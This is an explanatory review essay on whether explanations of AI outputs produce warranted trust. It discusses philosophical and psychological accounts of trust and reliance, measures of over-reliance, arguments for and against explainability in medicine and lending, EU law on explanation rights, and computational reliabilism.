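# Whether explanations produce warranted trust in AI decision-making

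## What trust, reliance, warrant and explanation mean

Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists who study trust in artificial intelligence (AI) ask when people act on the output of AI systems, what attitude people take towards those systems, and whether that attitude is reasonable. Explanation is central to the debate. Many current systems reach their outputs through calculations that nobody can follow, and the field of explainable AI (XAI) developed partly in the hope that people who could see the reasons for an output would know when to trust it.

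Suppose a dermatologist judges a mole harmless, but a program that classifies photographs of skin labels it a melanoma. Removing the mole will leave a scar, but leaving it could kill the patient if the program is right. To decide whether it is reasonable to follow the program, the dermatologist might want to know which parts of the photograph led to the label, or how often the program is right about moles like this one. A colleague who has used the program for six months might ask for neither, having learned that it makes mistakes when hair lies across the mole. Comparing these grounds for following the program requires separate terms, because people use "trust" for several different things in everyday speech.

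### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Relying on the program means acting on its output. The dermatologist who books the excision relies on the program even if she dislikes it and follows it only because the hospital expects her to. Trust requires something more, and philosophers disagree about what. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the philosophical literature, describes trust as reliance plus an "extra factor". A patient relies on a physician's training to produce the right diagnosis. A patient who trusts the physician also expects the physician to act in the patient's interest, and will feel betrayed on learning otherwise, whereas a patient who merely relied on the physician would be disappointed.

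Candidates for the extra factor that distinguishes trust from reliance include goodwill, commitment and moral responsibility, and a program seems to have none of these. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) concludes that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible. Ryan accepts that AI satisfies one philosophical account of trust, on which trusting means predicting good performance, but argues that this account describes only reliance. Others look for the extra factor in the user. Durán and Pozzi report a proposal by Ferrario, Loi and Viganò that trust is reliance without monitoring. On this proposal, a physician who checks a system's recommendations and finds them good comes to trust the system when she stops checking. Durán and Pozzi are not convinced, since people rely on many things they never check.

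Psychologists tend to be less troubled by the possibility that trust in AI is a conceptual mistake. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, grant that it may strictly be one but point out that people trust AI anyway. They cite a study whose participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Whether or not we call it trust, a person who stops checking a system's outputs needs a better justification than one who acts on a single output after looking it over, because someone who has stopped checking will be slow to notice if the system gets worse.

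Trust belongs to the user, while trustworthiness is the system's capacity to do what the user trusts it to do. Either can exist without the other. Durán and Pozzi give the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist in Britain for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her because they did not know this. Conversely, prejudice leads people to withhold trust from those who deserve it.

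How people feel about a system also differs from how they use it. Everett and colleagues describe people who say they trust a system but never use it. They also describe a cross-cultural study in which participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements by similar amounts on the advice of either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' reports of how much they relied on an AI correlated only moderately (r = 0.425) with how often they followed it. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor guide to whether people will follow an AI's incorrect advice.

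### When trust is warranted

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) set out to define exactly when trust in an AI system is warranted. They argue that trust exists only when the user stands to lose something and knows it. For example, a loan officer can trust an AI credit score only if the officer stands to lose something from a default and understands that the score could be wrong. By this definition, asking people whether they trust a model when nothing is at stake does not measure trust.

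The user also trusts the system to do something in particular, which Jacovi and colleagues call a contract. The contract might be to give correct answers, to treat applicants of different races alike, or to keep data private. A system can fulfill one contract and break another, so asking whether a user trusts it only makes sense for a specific contract. The contract also has to specify the context, since a medical classifier may do well on patients like those in its training data and badly on rarer ones.

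Jacovi and colleagues argue that trusting a model to be correct, the contract most people have in mind, means having access to the patterns that separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones. They imagine two models that each get half of a set of yes-or-no questions right. One answers at random. The other is reliably better on some groups of cases than on others, and an explanation reveals which groups, so a user can trust it on the right cases even though it is no more accurate on average. Similarly, the dermatologist who knows only that the program is right nine times in ten still most needs some idea of whether it is wrong about this mole.

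A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping that contract, and trust in the system is warranted if that capability causes the trust. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate this causal requirement with a polished interface. Well-funded projects tend to have both good models and good interfaces, so a user who trusts whatever looks professional will often be trusting a good model. But making the model worse would leave the interface, and therefore the trust, unchanged. Such trust is unwarranted even when the model is excellent and nothing goes wrong. Distrust is likewise warranted when the system's incapacity causes it, and some warranted distrust makes an imperfect system safer to use.

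The definition suggests a way to test how much trust is warranted. Researchers can measure how much people trust the system, then change its actual trustworthiness, for instance by handicapping it or by secretly replacing it with something that always gives the right answer. They then measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

This definition of warranted trust is simple to state but awkward to test. The dermatologist learns whether a mole was cancerous only when the pathology report arrives, and may never learn about the moles she left alone. If someone degraded the program on Monday, her trust on Friday would be unchanged, even if it was based on a sound record. A hospital that audits the program every year and would withdraw it after a bad result also ties her trust to the program's quality, but with a delay of up to a year. The definition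 requires only that changing the system could in theory change the trust. It doesn't specify how quickly or through whom, and both matter a great deal in a working clinic. Jacovi and colleagues call methods for evaluating warrant underdeveloped.

Warrant is easy to confuse with calibration, the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's reliability, but trust can match reliability by luck. A user who places high trust in every program with an attractive interface will be well calibrated towards those that happen to be reliable. Even perfect calibration can be of little use in judging individual cases, because a user may know precisely that a system errs in 20 cases out of 100 and have no idea which 20. This is a problem for the usual expectation, stated in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a study of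 dermatologists, that correctly calibrated trust should lead people to follow good advice and reject bad.

Jacovi and colleagues distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic sources of warranted trust. Trust is intrinsic when it comes from the system's reasoning, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respectable studies. It requires that the user understand the reasoning the system actually used, and that this reasoning match the user's prior idea of how to reason about such a problem. A layperson shown a perfectly clear model of an expert task gains no intrinsic trust from it, because they have no prior idea of what good reasoning about that task looks like. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what actually produced the output. An unfaithful explanation can satisfy users without giving them an understanding of the system's actual reasoning.

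Extrinsic trust comes from behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. For an AI system, the evidence may be an expert's assessment, its results in use, or its results on a test set (cases with known answers). Results in use are realistic, but often nobody knows the right answers. Test sets can target a particular contract, such as equal accuracy across races, but may not resemble the cases to come. Extrinsic trust therefore needs a trustworthy evaluation as well as a trustworthy system. If the dermatologist's program was tested on photographs of pale skin, its score is weak evidence of its accuracy for a patient with dark skin.

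Most patients and loan applicants seem unable to form intrinsic trust because they lack the expertise it requires. An explanation may still affect their trust indirectly, if a specialist reads it and vouches for the system. For them, the explanation is then extrinsic evidence, and its value depends on the specialist.

### Opacity and the kinds of explanation

A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Durán and Pozzi distinguish several reasons for this. Some code is proprietary or hard to decipher, and some models contain quantities that correspond to nothing recognisable in the world. The hardest reason to overcome is the limits of human cognition. Even if the code were published, nobody could halt a deep neural network (a model built from many layers of simple numerical units) partway through a calculation and account for the value of every variable,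 let alone work out the next step.

One response to opacity is to use a model simple enough to read. A developer might train a small decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, so that anyone can trace a case from the first question to the answer. The usual recourse for opaque models is a post hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method or the model itself produces afterward.

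Feature attributions, the most familiar sort of explanation, score how much each part of the input counted for or against the output. LIME produces them by running the model on many altered copies of a single case and fitting a simple, readable model to the results. If a system classes a patient as having flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. SHAP, another common method, scores each feature by the average difference it makes to the output when added to different combinations of the others. For images, the attribution is usually a heatmap that colours each region by its estimated effect on the output.

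Durán and Pozzi describe such a report for "Mr. X", a 23-year-old man from Vietnam whom a model classed as having a low income despite $14,000 in capital gains. A reader might suspect that his origins counted against him. The report attributed the result mainly to his marital status, relationship and education, which is useful to know but does not show whether the classification was correct.

Other explanations work by comparison. Example-based explanations show past cases that the model represents as most similar to the new one, along with their known answers. For a counterfactual explanation, a program searches for a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as the extra income that would have secured a loan. Language models can also give written reasons before or after an answer. They generate these reasons word by word, like any other text, and the reasons may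 or may not be faithful.

### Counting good and bad reliance

Whether any of these explanations helps can be judged partly by counting how often people follow right and wrong AI advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes over-reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is a state of mind. A doctor who follows an incorrect AI diagnosis over-relies on the system, even if they doubt the diagnosis. Under-reliance means rejecting the system's advice when it is right. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and not when it is wrong.

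Over-reliance can be measured as the share of the system's wrong answers that a user follows, and under-reliance as the share of its right answers that the user rejects. In a hypothetical example, an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. User A sees only its answers, while User B also sees explanations. When either user rejects the AI's answer, they make their own decision and are right half the time.

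| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (of 80) | 72 | 78 |
| Wrong answers followed (of 20) | 16 | 19 |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 2.5% |
| Over-reliance | 80% | 95% |
| Cases where the user rejects the AI | 12 | 3 |
| Cases the user gets right in the end | 78 | 79.5 |

B follows the AI more and scores higher, so the explanations would appear to work in a study that measured only agreement and accuracy. But B is worse at telling right advice from wrong. A is 10 percentage points more likely to follow a right answer than a wrong one, while B is only 2.5 points more likely. The difference is smaller for B partly because someone who accepts nearly all advice must accept right and wrong answers at similar rates. Psychologists correct for this with signal detection theory, which separates a general readiness to say yes from the ability to tell cases apart. Its sensitivity score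 is about 0.44 for A and 0.32 for B, so B is still worse, but by a smaller margin.

Both users do worse than the AI alone, which scores 80. B has gained on A mainly by coming closer to copying it. (In a task with only two possible answers, rejecting right advice always gives a wrong result and rejecting wrong advice a right one. The scores are then 76 and 79, and the order is the same.)

The pattern in these invented numbers also appeared in a real experiment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with AI advice. Explanations improved accuracy by making people follow the advice more, but did not make them better at spotting its errors. The researchers stress that team accuracy alone cannot reveal this, since it can rise either because people accept right advice more often or because they get better at telling right advice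 from wrong. Accuracy is still the most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026).

Counting which answers a user followed doesn't show whether the user would have reached them anyway. If A had already reached 60 of those 72 right answers unaided, only the other 12 show anything about how A treats advice. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore ask participants to decide once alone and again after seeing the AI's answer. These paired decisions give two ratios. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they began wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their own answer when they began right and the AI was wrong. An aid that raises the first ratio and lowers the second has made people more willing to follow the AI,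 but not better at judging when it is right.

A deeper objection comes from Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, who argue that the usual definition leads to contradictions. User A shows how. Of A's 22 errors, 16 came from following wrong advice, which looks like over-reliance. Yet A would have scored 80 by never rejecting anything, which looks like under-reliance. Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree:

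γ = Pr(final choice = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own).

The appropriate level of reliance is the γ of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both recommendations and picks whichever is more likely to be right. A person over-relies if their γ is higher than this and under-relies if it is lower. The framework divides a person's shortfall from the ideal score into two losses. Reliance loss is what the ideal decision-maker would lose if held to the person's γ. Discrimination loss is the rest, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

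People cannot see in advance which of a system's answers are wrong, so a person who accepts a wrong answer from a good system may still have decided well. A high over-reliance rate shows that users are not catching the system's mistakes, but it does not show that they could have caught them or were unreasonable to accept the answers. Whether their reliance was warranted depends on what evidence they had or could have had, and people disagree about which kind of evidence should count.

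### Three positions

Some hold that the dermatologist needs explanations, and that explainability should guide how developers build AI. Others hold that tested reliability can warrant her trust even if nobody can say how the program works. A third position is that she needs a trial period, also called an accustomisation period. During this period she uses the program under supervision for a limited time and learns when to rely on it, before anyone gives its output full weight.

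## The case for making explainability a guide to AI development

People who call for explainable AI may mean that nobody should use an opaque system for important decisions, or only that developers should aim for explainability but may give it up for a good reason. The second demand is easier to defend. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, treats explicability as a prima facie duty, one that holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. "Explicability" is the philosopher Luciano Floridi's term for being both intelligible and accountable. Similarly, a doctor's duty to benefit a patient gives way when the patient refuses treatment.

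On Cheon's view, a hospital could justify using an inscrutable diagnostic system because it was more accurate, and an emergency service could justify one because explanations took too long to produce. Detailed explanations can also reveal private information. But anyone who overrides the duty to explain needs a good reason, and Cheon adds that the trade-off is legitimate only if the people it affects accept it. The duty covers only morally significant uses, so nobody has to explain the moves of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go.

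Many people who write about medical AI reject even a qualified requirement for explainability. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. Agreement is difficult partly because the arguments for explainability start from different premises and concern different people, so an objection that defeats one may not affect the others.

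### Trust needs reasons

Suppose a broker earns a client a good return by investing in coal plants, knowing that the client is committed to fighting climate change. The client could reasonably feel betrayed. Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, uses a case like this to argue that trust depends on how and why someone does a task as well as on whether they succeed. The argument can be set out in four steps:

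1. It is fitting to trust someone with a task only if there is good reason to believe that they are competent and would act on the truster's behalf.
2. Nobody can have good reason to believe the second part without some insight into how and why the person would do the task.
3. An opaque AI system gives no such insight, however accurate it is.
4. So it is not fitting to trust an opaque AI system, although people may still rely on it.

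Von Eschenbach asks for a fairly modest kind of insight. A patient needs to know the reasons for a particular decision. They don't need to know the biochemistry behind a prescription, and a full description of the doctor's brain would not help. Researchers built a neural network called Deep Patient from the records of 700,000 patients. It predicted diseases such as schizophrenia and diabetes better than simpler programs did, but the researchers could not tell a patient even which factors lay behind a prediction.

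The second premise seems the weakest. One of von Eschenbach's main examples is COMPAS, a program that several US courts have used to predict whether offenders will commit further crimes. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk much more often than white defendants, though other researchers have disputed the analysis. ProPublica compared the program's scores with what defendants later did, which didn't require an explanation of any score. An audit of outputs can therefore provide evidence about whether a system respects people's interests, at least their interest in equal treatment across groups. It is much less useful to a defendant who wants to know whether the program misjudged her own case.

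Von Eschenbach's final position is also milder than the four steps suggest. A patient can trust a physician who trusts a technician, and only the technician has to understand the explanation.

### Accurate systems can lead to bad decisions

In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) tries to persuade people who care only about results and might be unmoved by an argument about what makes trust fitting. When the stakes are high, a person usually makes the final decision, and the result depends on how well that person judges when to rely on the system. People judge this badly if they have only an output and an accuracy score. If explanations would help them judge better, an accurate but opaque system may lead to worse decisions than a less accurate system that people can understand.

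There is good evidence that people can make worse decisions with a more accurate AI system. Buijsman describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one. They also spent less time on the task and clicked on less. Accuracy scores don't seem to guide people very well either. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues, people agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

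But these results don't show that explanations would solve the problem, and Buijsman concedes that the usual kinds have made little or no difference in most experiments. He responds that participants in these experiments also became no better at predicting what the system would do. They hadn't really understood it, so the experiments provide little evidence about what understanding would achieve. This may be right, but it makes the claim hard to test, since one could dismiss any explanation that doesn't help by saying it didn't produce understanding. Buijsman has more direct support from a few experiments in which explanations made it easier to check the answer. His argument is also still useful to developers despite the failure of current methods, because if people need to understand a system and heatmaps don't help them do so, developers have a reason to look for something better.

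Explanations might also help people correct mistakes after a decision has been made. Someone appealing a decision can correct a wrong address without knowing anything about the model, but they have to know the reasoning to dispute it. Developers also need to know the cause of a mistake to stop it from recurring. The cause was fairly obvious when Tesla's software slowed cars down on the highway after mistaking the full moon for an orange traffic light, which has a similar shape and colour, but most errors are subtler. Even when developers know the cause, often all they can do is retrain the system on different data. Buijsman sees some promise in research that identifies the parts of a neural network behind a behaviour and alters them directly, though the side effects are hard to foresee.

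His argument is limited because people who care only about results have no reason to reject an opaque system that leads to better results in practice despite these difficulties.

### When a less accurate system might help patients more

*The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) favours interpretable systems, which clinicians can understand, even if they are somewhat less accurate. The bioethicist Alex John London has called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", because less accurate systems put patients at risk. The paper replies that a blanket preference for accuracy could also be lethal.

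Part of their case holds even if it is unreasonable for clinicians to avoid systems they cannot understand. If clinicians do avoid them, a more accurate but opaque system will go unused, so a developer who wants to help patients has reason to build one that clinicians will adopt.

Hatherley and colleagues also think the preference can be justified, because a diagnosis helps a patient only if a clinician interprets it well and acts on it. In a study they cite, some pathologists wanted AI to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas, which they would then examine themselves. For that purpose, understanding why the system picked out an area could matter more than a few points of accuracy. Experts are also prone to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even after seeing it perform well, especially when the program seems opaque.

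A hypothetical example shows how this could outweigh a difference in accuracy. Suppose a clinician working alone is right in 80% of cases, an opaque system in 92% and an interpretable one in 88%. She follows the opaque system in half of cases and the interpretable one in 90%, and she is no more likely to follow either system when it is right than when it is wrong. She will then be right 86% of the time with the opaque system and 87.2% with the interpretable one. But if someone could persuade her to follow the opaque system in 90% of cases, she would be right 90.8% of the time. The argument is therefore only as strong as the claim that nothing other than interpretability would overcome her reluctance. Experience with the system or good evidence from trials might also overcome it.

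Hatherley and colleagues doubt that adding post hoc explanations can make an accurate system explainable as well. These explanations only approximate the model's calculations, so a clinician has two systems to worry about. Describing how a system reached its output is also different from justifying that output. A heatmap, for example, might show which part of a scan led to a high-risk rating without giving a physician who disagrees any reason to accept the rating.

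Developers may not have to give up much accuracy to make their models explainable. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that simple models often perform about as well as neural networks when the data consist of meaningful categories, as medical records often do. Buijsman reports that studies have not found a clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Where an interpretable model is equally accurate, even someone who, like London, puts accuracy first has no reason to prefer the opaque one.

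### What decision-makers owe to decision-subjects

Suppose a bank's loan officers have learned from experience exactly when to rely on its credit model. An applicant they reject still doesn't know why. Better training for the officers or a more accurate model wouldn't give the applicant a reason.

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people in the applicant's position have a right to an explanation. In Vredenburgh's account, people have a right to something if they need it to protect a weighty and widespread interest from a standing threat, and if the burden of providing it is tolerable. The interest here is informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's interests to decision-makers and to adapt one's behaviour to their rules. It matters most in hierarchical institutions that people have not chosen to join. Vredenburgh argues that opacity threatens this interest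 and that explanations can protect it without too great a burden. These explanations should cover how the rules led to the decision and what justifies those rules.

Such explanations would help the loan applicant. If she learns that her credit card debt counted against her, she can pay it off before applying again. If she learns that the bank attributed her brother's debt to her, she can challenge the decision. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, similarly defends transparency because people need it to shape their lives according to their own goals. Vaassen also points out that opacity sometimes comes from an institution's failure to tell people that it uses AI, rather than from the technology itself.

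In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue that decision-makers owe people "duties of consideration", which concern both what they believe about a person and how they act. They argue that automated systems sometimes lead decision-makers to violate these duties. For example, a parole board that follows a score it cannot interpret may not know whether a prisoner's efforts to reform affected the score. Grant and colleagues consider such violations a weighty but not necessarily decisive reason against opaque systems.

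The philosopher Scott Robbins thinks the explanation should go to the loan officer rather than the applicant, because the officer has to decide whether to accept the model's output. The applicant might learn that her debts were too high relative to her income, but without knowing about lending she cannot tell whether this was a good reason to reject her. Cheon replies that this shows only that an explanation may not be enough on its own. The applicant could take it to someone who does know about lending, but only if she receives it. Cheon concludes that both should get explanations, the officer to make an informed decision and the applicant so that her trust is warranted.

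Cheon accepts that people can trust some things without explanations, such as a pill that tests have shown to be safe and effective, as long as they know when to take it. A credit model is different because people expect decisions about them to be fair as well as correct, and a record of correct predictions does not show whether the decisions were fair. The argument for explainability is therefore stronger for loans, parole and hiring than for diagnosing moles, where the patient mainly wants the right answer. Patients also need to make informed choices about treatment, but a dermatologist who uses an opaque program can still explain the risks of surgery and her own reasons for recommending it. Blackman and Veerapen complain that many arguments for explainability treat using an opaque system as if it meant letting the system decide.

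Other philosophers reject a general right. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that it is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Feasibility is a serious concern because, if nobody can give a faithful account of how a model reached a decision, a right to one might encourage companies to provide a plausible story instead. One alternative is to publish the system's goals, error rates, known biases and appeals procedure. Buijsman, who has proposed such a scheme, thinks this would help people challenge the system as a whole. But a generally acceptable system can still make a mistake about one applicant, and this information wouldn't help her find it.

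### Explanation in law and policy

Concern for decision-subjects has clearly influenced European law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. Someone facing such a decision can obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", and can usually contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers have disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to explanation. The regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in its non-binding preamble.

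The EU Court of Justice settled part of the dispute in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that people in this position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a complex formula does not meet this standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. Such an explanation would help the customer plan, but it would not show whether the agency's rule was sensible. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must submit the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the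 customer's.

The EU AI Act of 2024 goes further for systems that it classes as high-risk, including many that companies use for hiring and credit scoring. Three of its articles matter most here:

| Article | Who benefits | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Organisations using the system | Enough transparency to interpret its output and use it appropriately |
| 14 | People overseeing the system | The ability to understand its limits, resist over-reliance and overrule it |
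| 86 | Decision-subjects | On request, a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

The first two address the problem Buijsman describes, in which people have to supervise a system they do not understand. Article 86 also covers decisions in which a person had the final say, provided that person relied on the system's output and the decision significantly affects the person subject to it. It does not apply to systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, so it would not generally help a patient who wanted to know why a program had labelled a mole a melanoma.

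The Act became law in August 2024, but these three articles were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14. They would then apply by December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and by August 2028 at the latest for products such as medical devices. GDPR rights do not depend on this timetable.

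Australia's policy on AI in government took effect in September 2024, and a revised version followed in December 2025. It requires agencies to publish statements about how they use AI. These statements describe an agency's practices without explaining to a person why the agency decided against them. The country's AI ethics principles call for explainability and ways to contest decisions, but they are voluntary.

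### Whether explanations can add to trust

Ferrario and Loi (2022) argue in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* that explanations do not add to users' trust. They treat trust as reliance without monitoring. Explanations would foster warranted trust only if they justified a belief that the system is trustworthy and this belief led users to monitor it less. Ferrario and Loi think neither is likely. Developers can measure a system's reliability without explaining it, and a doctor who reads an explanation to decide whether to accept an output is monitoring the system. Explanations may help developers fix faults, but then the improved reliability, which they can confirm by testing, is what justifies the trust.

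Ferrario and Loi reach a different conclusion about the public. Patients usually depend on a doctor who uses AI, and the paper calls the doctor and the AI together an "AI-user dyad". It imagines a dermatologist who disagrees with a program that is more accurate than doctors of similar experience. A heatmap shows that the program based its answer on pixels far from the lesion, so the dermatologist ignores the answer. If explanations help doctors catch errors like this, the pair becomes more reliable, and patients have more reason to trust it, partly because the doctor does not trust the program completely.

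Defenders of explainability can accept most of this. Buijsman's aim is better decisions, and explanations could improve decisions whether or not they increase doctors' trust. Defenders can also question the claim about users. Ferrario and Loi themselves describe a physician who is justified in monitoring a system very little because he has learned its error patterns and discussed its internal logic in depth with the engineers. Those discussions sound a lot like explanations. Explanations might also show which cases a system gets wrong, as Jacovi and colleagues suggest, so that users could reasonably check the others less.

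Ferrario and Loi make a more positive claim about the public. They suggest that patients can use explainability as a proxy for how reliable particular doctors are when using particular systems, since hardly any data exist on this. Explainability is a good proxy only if explanations help users catch errors, which they did not do in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues. If doctors respond similarly, patients who find an explainable system reassuring will be trusting it for a bad reason.

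Narayanan and Tan raise a related problem in *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* (2023). Explanations are useful only if people think about them critically, whereas trusting a system means putting questions about its reliability out of mind. A hospital that wants its doctors to trust a system and scrutinise its explanations is asking them to hold incompatible attitudes. Narayanan and Tan suggest rethinking what trust and explainability involve, or having some people trust the system and others scrutinise its explanations.

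Giving the roles to different people seems workable. An auditor could study a system's explanations and vouch for it to doctors who do not read them. One doctor could also take both attitudes, at different times or towards different kinds of case. But doctors who stop asking questions may not notice if the system gets worse, so someone has to keep checking. Narayanan and Tan add that explanations remain useful after doctors stop scrutinising them, because investigators can use them to trace the cause of a malfunction. Their objection does little to weaken the rejected loan applicant's claim, since she wants an explanation so that she can question the decision.

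### Explaining the institution or the decision

If explanations of the model are so often inadequate, it might be better to explain why doctors should rely on the people who built and deployed it. Theunissen and Browning (2022) propose such "institutional explanations" in *Putting explainable AI in context*. These would cover what the designers were trying to achieve, how they involved clinicians, how the system performed in real clinics and when its next audit is due. Theunissen and Browning compare this with a surgical consent form, which reassures patients only because they already trust the medical profession.

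Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease shows why an accuracy score is not enough. It was about 90% accurate, but its developers had trained it on sharp, well-lit photographs. In clinics where many photographs were blurry or dark, it often could not read them and became a burden to the nurses. Validation can also go out of date. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many hospitals adopted an algorithm from the software company Epic to predict which patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think this may have been defensible when doctors knew almost nothing about the disease, but was no longer defensible eight months later, when the virus, the patients and the treatments had all changed.

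Theunissen and Browning also discuss a neural network that predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Doctors found this absurd, since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the prediction was correct because hospitals gave asthma patients more intensive care. Theunissen and Browning argue that a post hoc explanation would only have named asthma as the main factor, which would not have resolved the confusion. The doctors needed to know that the predictions assumed the usual care for each type of patient. Still, if they had seen that asthma was the main factor, they would have known what to ask about. That could have been vital if a hospital had planned to use the predictions to decide who could safely go home.

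An institutional explanation can help a doctor decide whether to use a system, but a loan applicant cannot learn from it why the bank turned her down. Buijsman proposes explaining the decision without explaining the model, by giving AI a role in which its output is not itself the proposed decision. For example, one system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and further tests instead of predicting whether the patient has the condition. The doctor then makes a diagnosis from the test results and can explain it without mentioning the AI. Similarly, a health insurer's system automatically pays claims that score above a threshold and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without AI assistance and can explain any rejection to the claimant.

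These arrangements let people use opaque systems while remaining able to explain the decisions that others are likely to contest. But the systems still influence those decisions. If the sepsis system fails to suggest an important test, the doctor may give an honest explanation of a wrong diagnosis, and nothing in it will reveal that a test was missing. Buijsman assumes that doctors will stay skilled enough to notice the omission.

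## The case that tested reliability can warrant trust without explanations

Doctors have often had good reason to use treatments that nobody could explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. They were justified because they had evidence that patients who took the drugs got better. London used these examples in a 2019 article to argue that hospitals should choose AI systems in the same way, by testing whether they work. One publication that Blackman and Veerapen reviewed likewise holds that clinicians don't need a detailed explanation of each recommendation if they are satisfied that the technology is accurate and reliable.

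London adds that theories have misled doctors. Some treatments became standard because a theory implied they should work, and the theory made it harder to check whether they did. These treatments turned out to harm patients. An explanation of an AI's output could do similar damage if it led a hospital to believe that testing was unnecessary.

Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, objects to the comparison with drugs. A doctor who cannot explain how lithium works can still explain why she prescribed it, by pointing to the patient's symptoms and to trials in similar patients. A diagnostic program takes over part of the reasoning that would give her such an explanation. The objection only partly succeeds. A dermatologist who follows a program's diagnosis can also give a reason, that the program was right about most similar moles, but she cannot say what about this mole suggests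 cancer. Buijsman grants that people may care more about their doctors' track record than about whether those doctors can give reasons.

To follow the comparison with drugs, developers would have to do more than publish an accuracy score. A drug trial compares patients who receive the drug with patients who do not. An equivalent trial of the mole program would randomly assign dermatologists to work with or without it, then count the missed melanomas and needless operations in each group. Aspirin also contains the same molecule as it did fifty years ago, whereas a developer may update a program every few months and a clinic may buy a new camera, and each change makes the old evidence a little less relevant.

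### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know why the process works. Someone with good eyesight can be justified in believing that a cat is on the mat without knowing anything about retinas. In 2021 Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma applied this view to medical AI under the name "computational reliabilism". Ganapini (2021) summarises their position in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, writing that researchers are justified in believing an AI system's results if its algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time.

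Nobody can observe reliability directly, so people have to infer it from indicators. Durán and Nico Formanek had earlier proposed four for computer simulations:

- verification and validation, which means checking that the code does what its designers intended and that its results match known cases
- robustness analysis, which means checking that small changes in the inputs or assumptions do not overturn the result
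- the history of successes and failures with similar methods
- the judgement of experts in the field

Ganapini's summary also mentions transparency as an indicator, so an explanation can count as evidence that a system is reliable, though a system can be reliable without one. Ganapini finds the indicators rather unclear, and they give a hospital no way to weigh a good validation study against two bad experiences elsewhere.

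Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanation tools cannot solve the problem of opacity. However convincing a heatmap looks, the dermatologist needs some reason to believe that it represents what the program did. If she can get one only by explaining the heatmap tool, she will need another tool for that, and so on without end. Buijsman replies that this regress does not arise, because most explanation tools are not themselves black boxes. A counterfactual explanation, for instance, correctly identifies a change that would have altered the output. The weakness of these tools is that they provide so little information. A heatmap might show that a shovel in a photograph mattered, without showing whether the program responded to its shape or its colour. Somebody still has to test an explanation tool before relying on it, so defenders of explanation need tested reliability as well.

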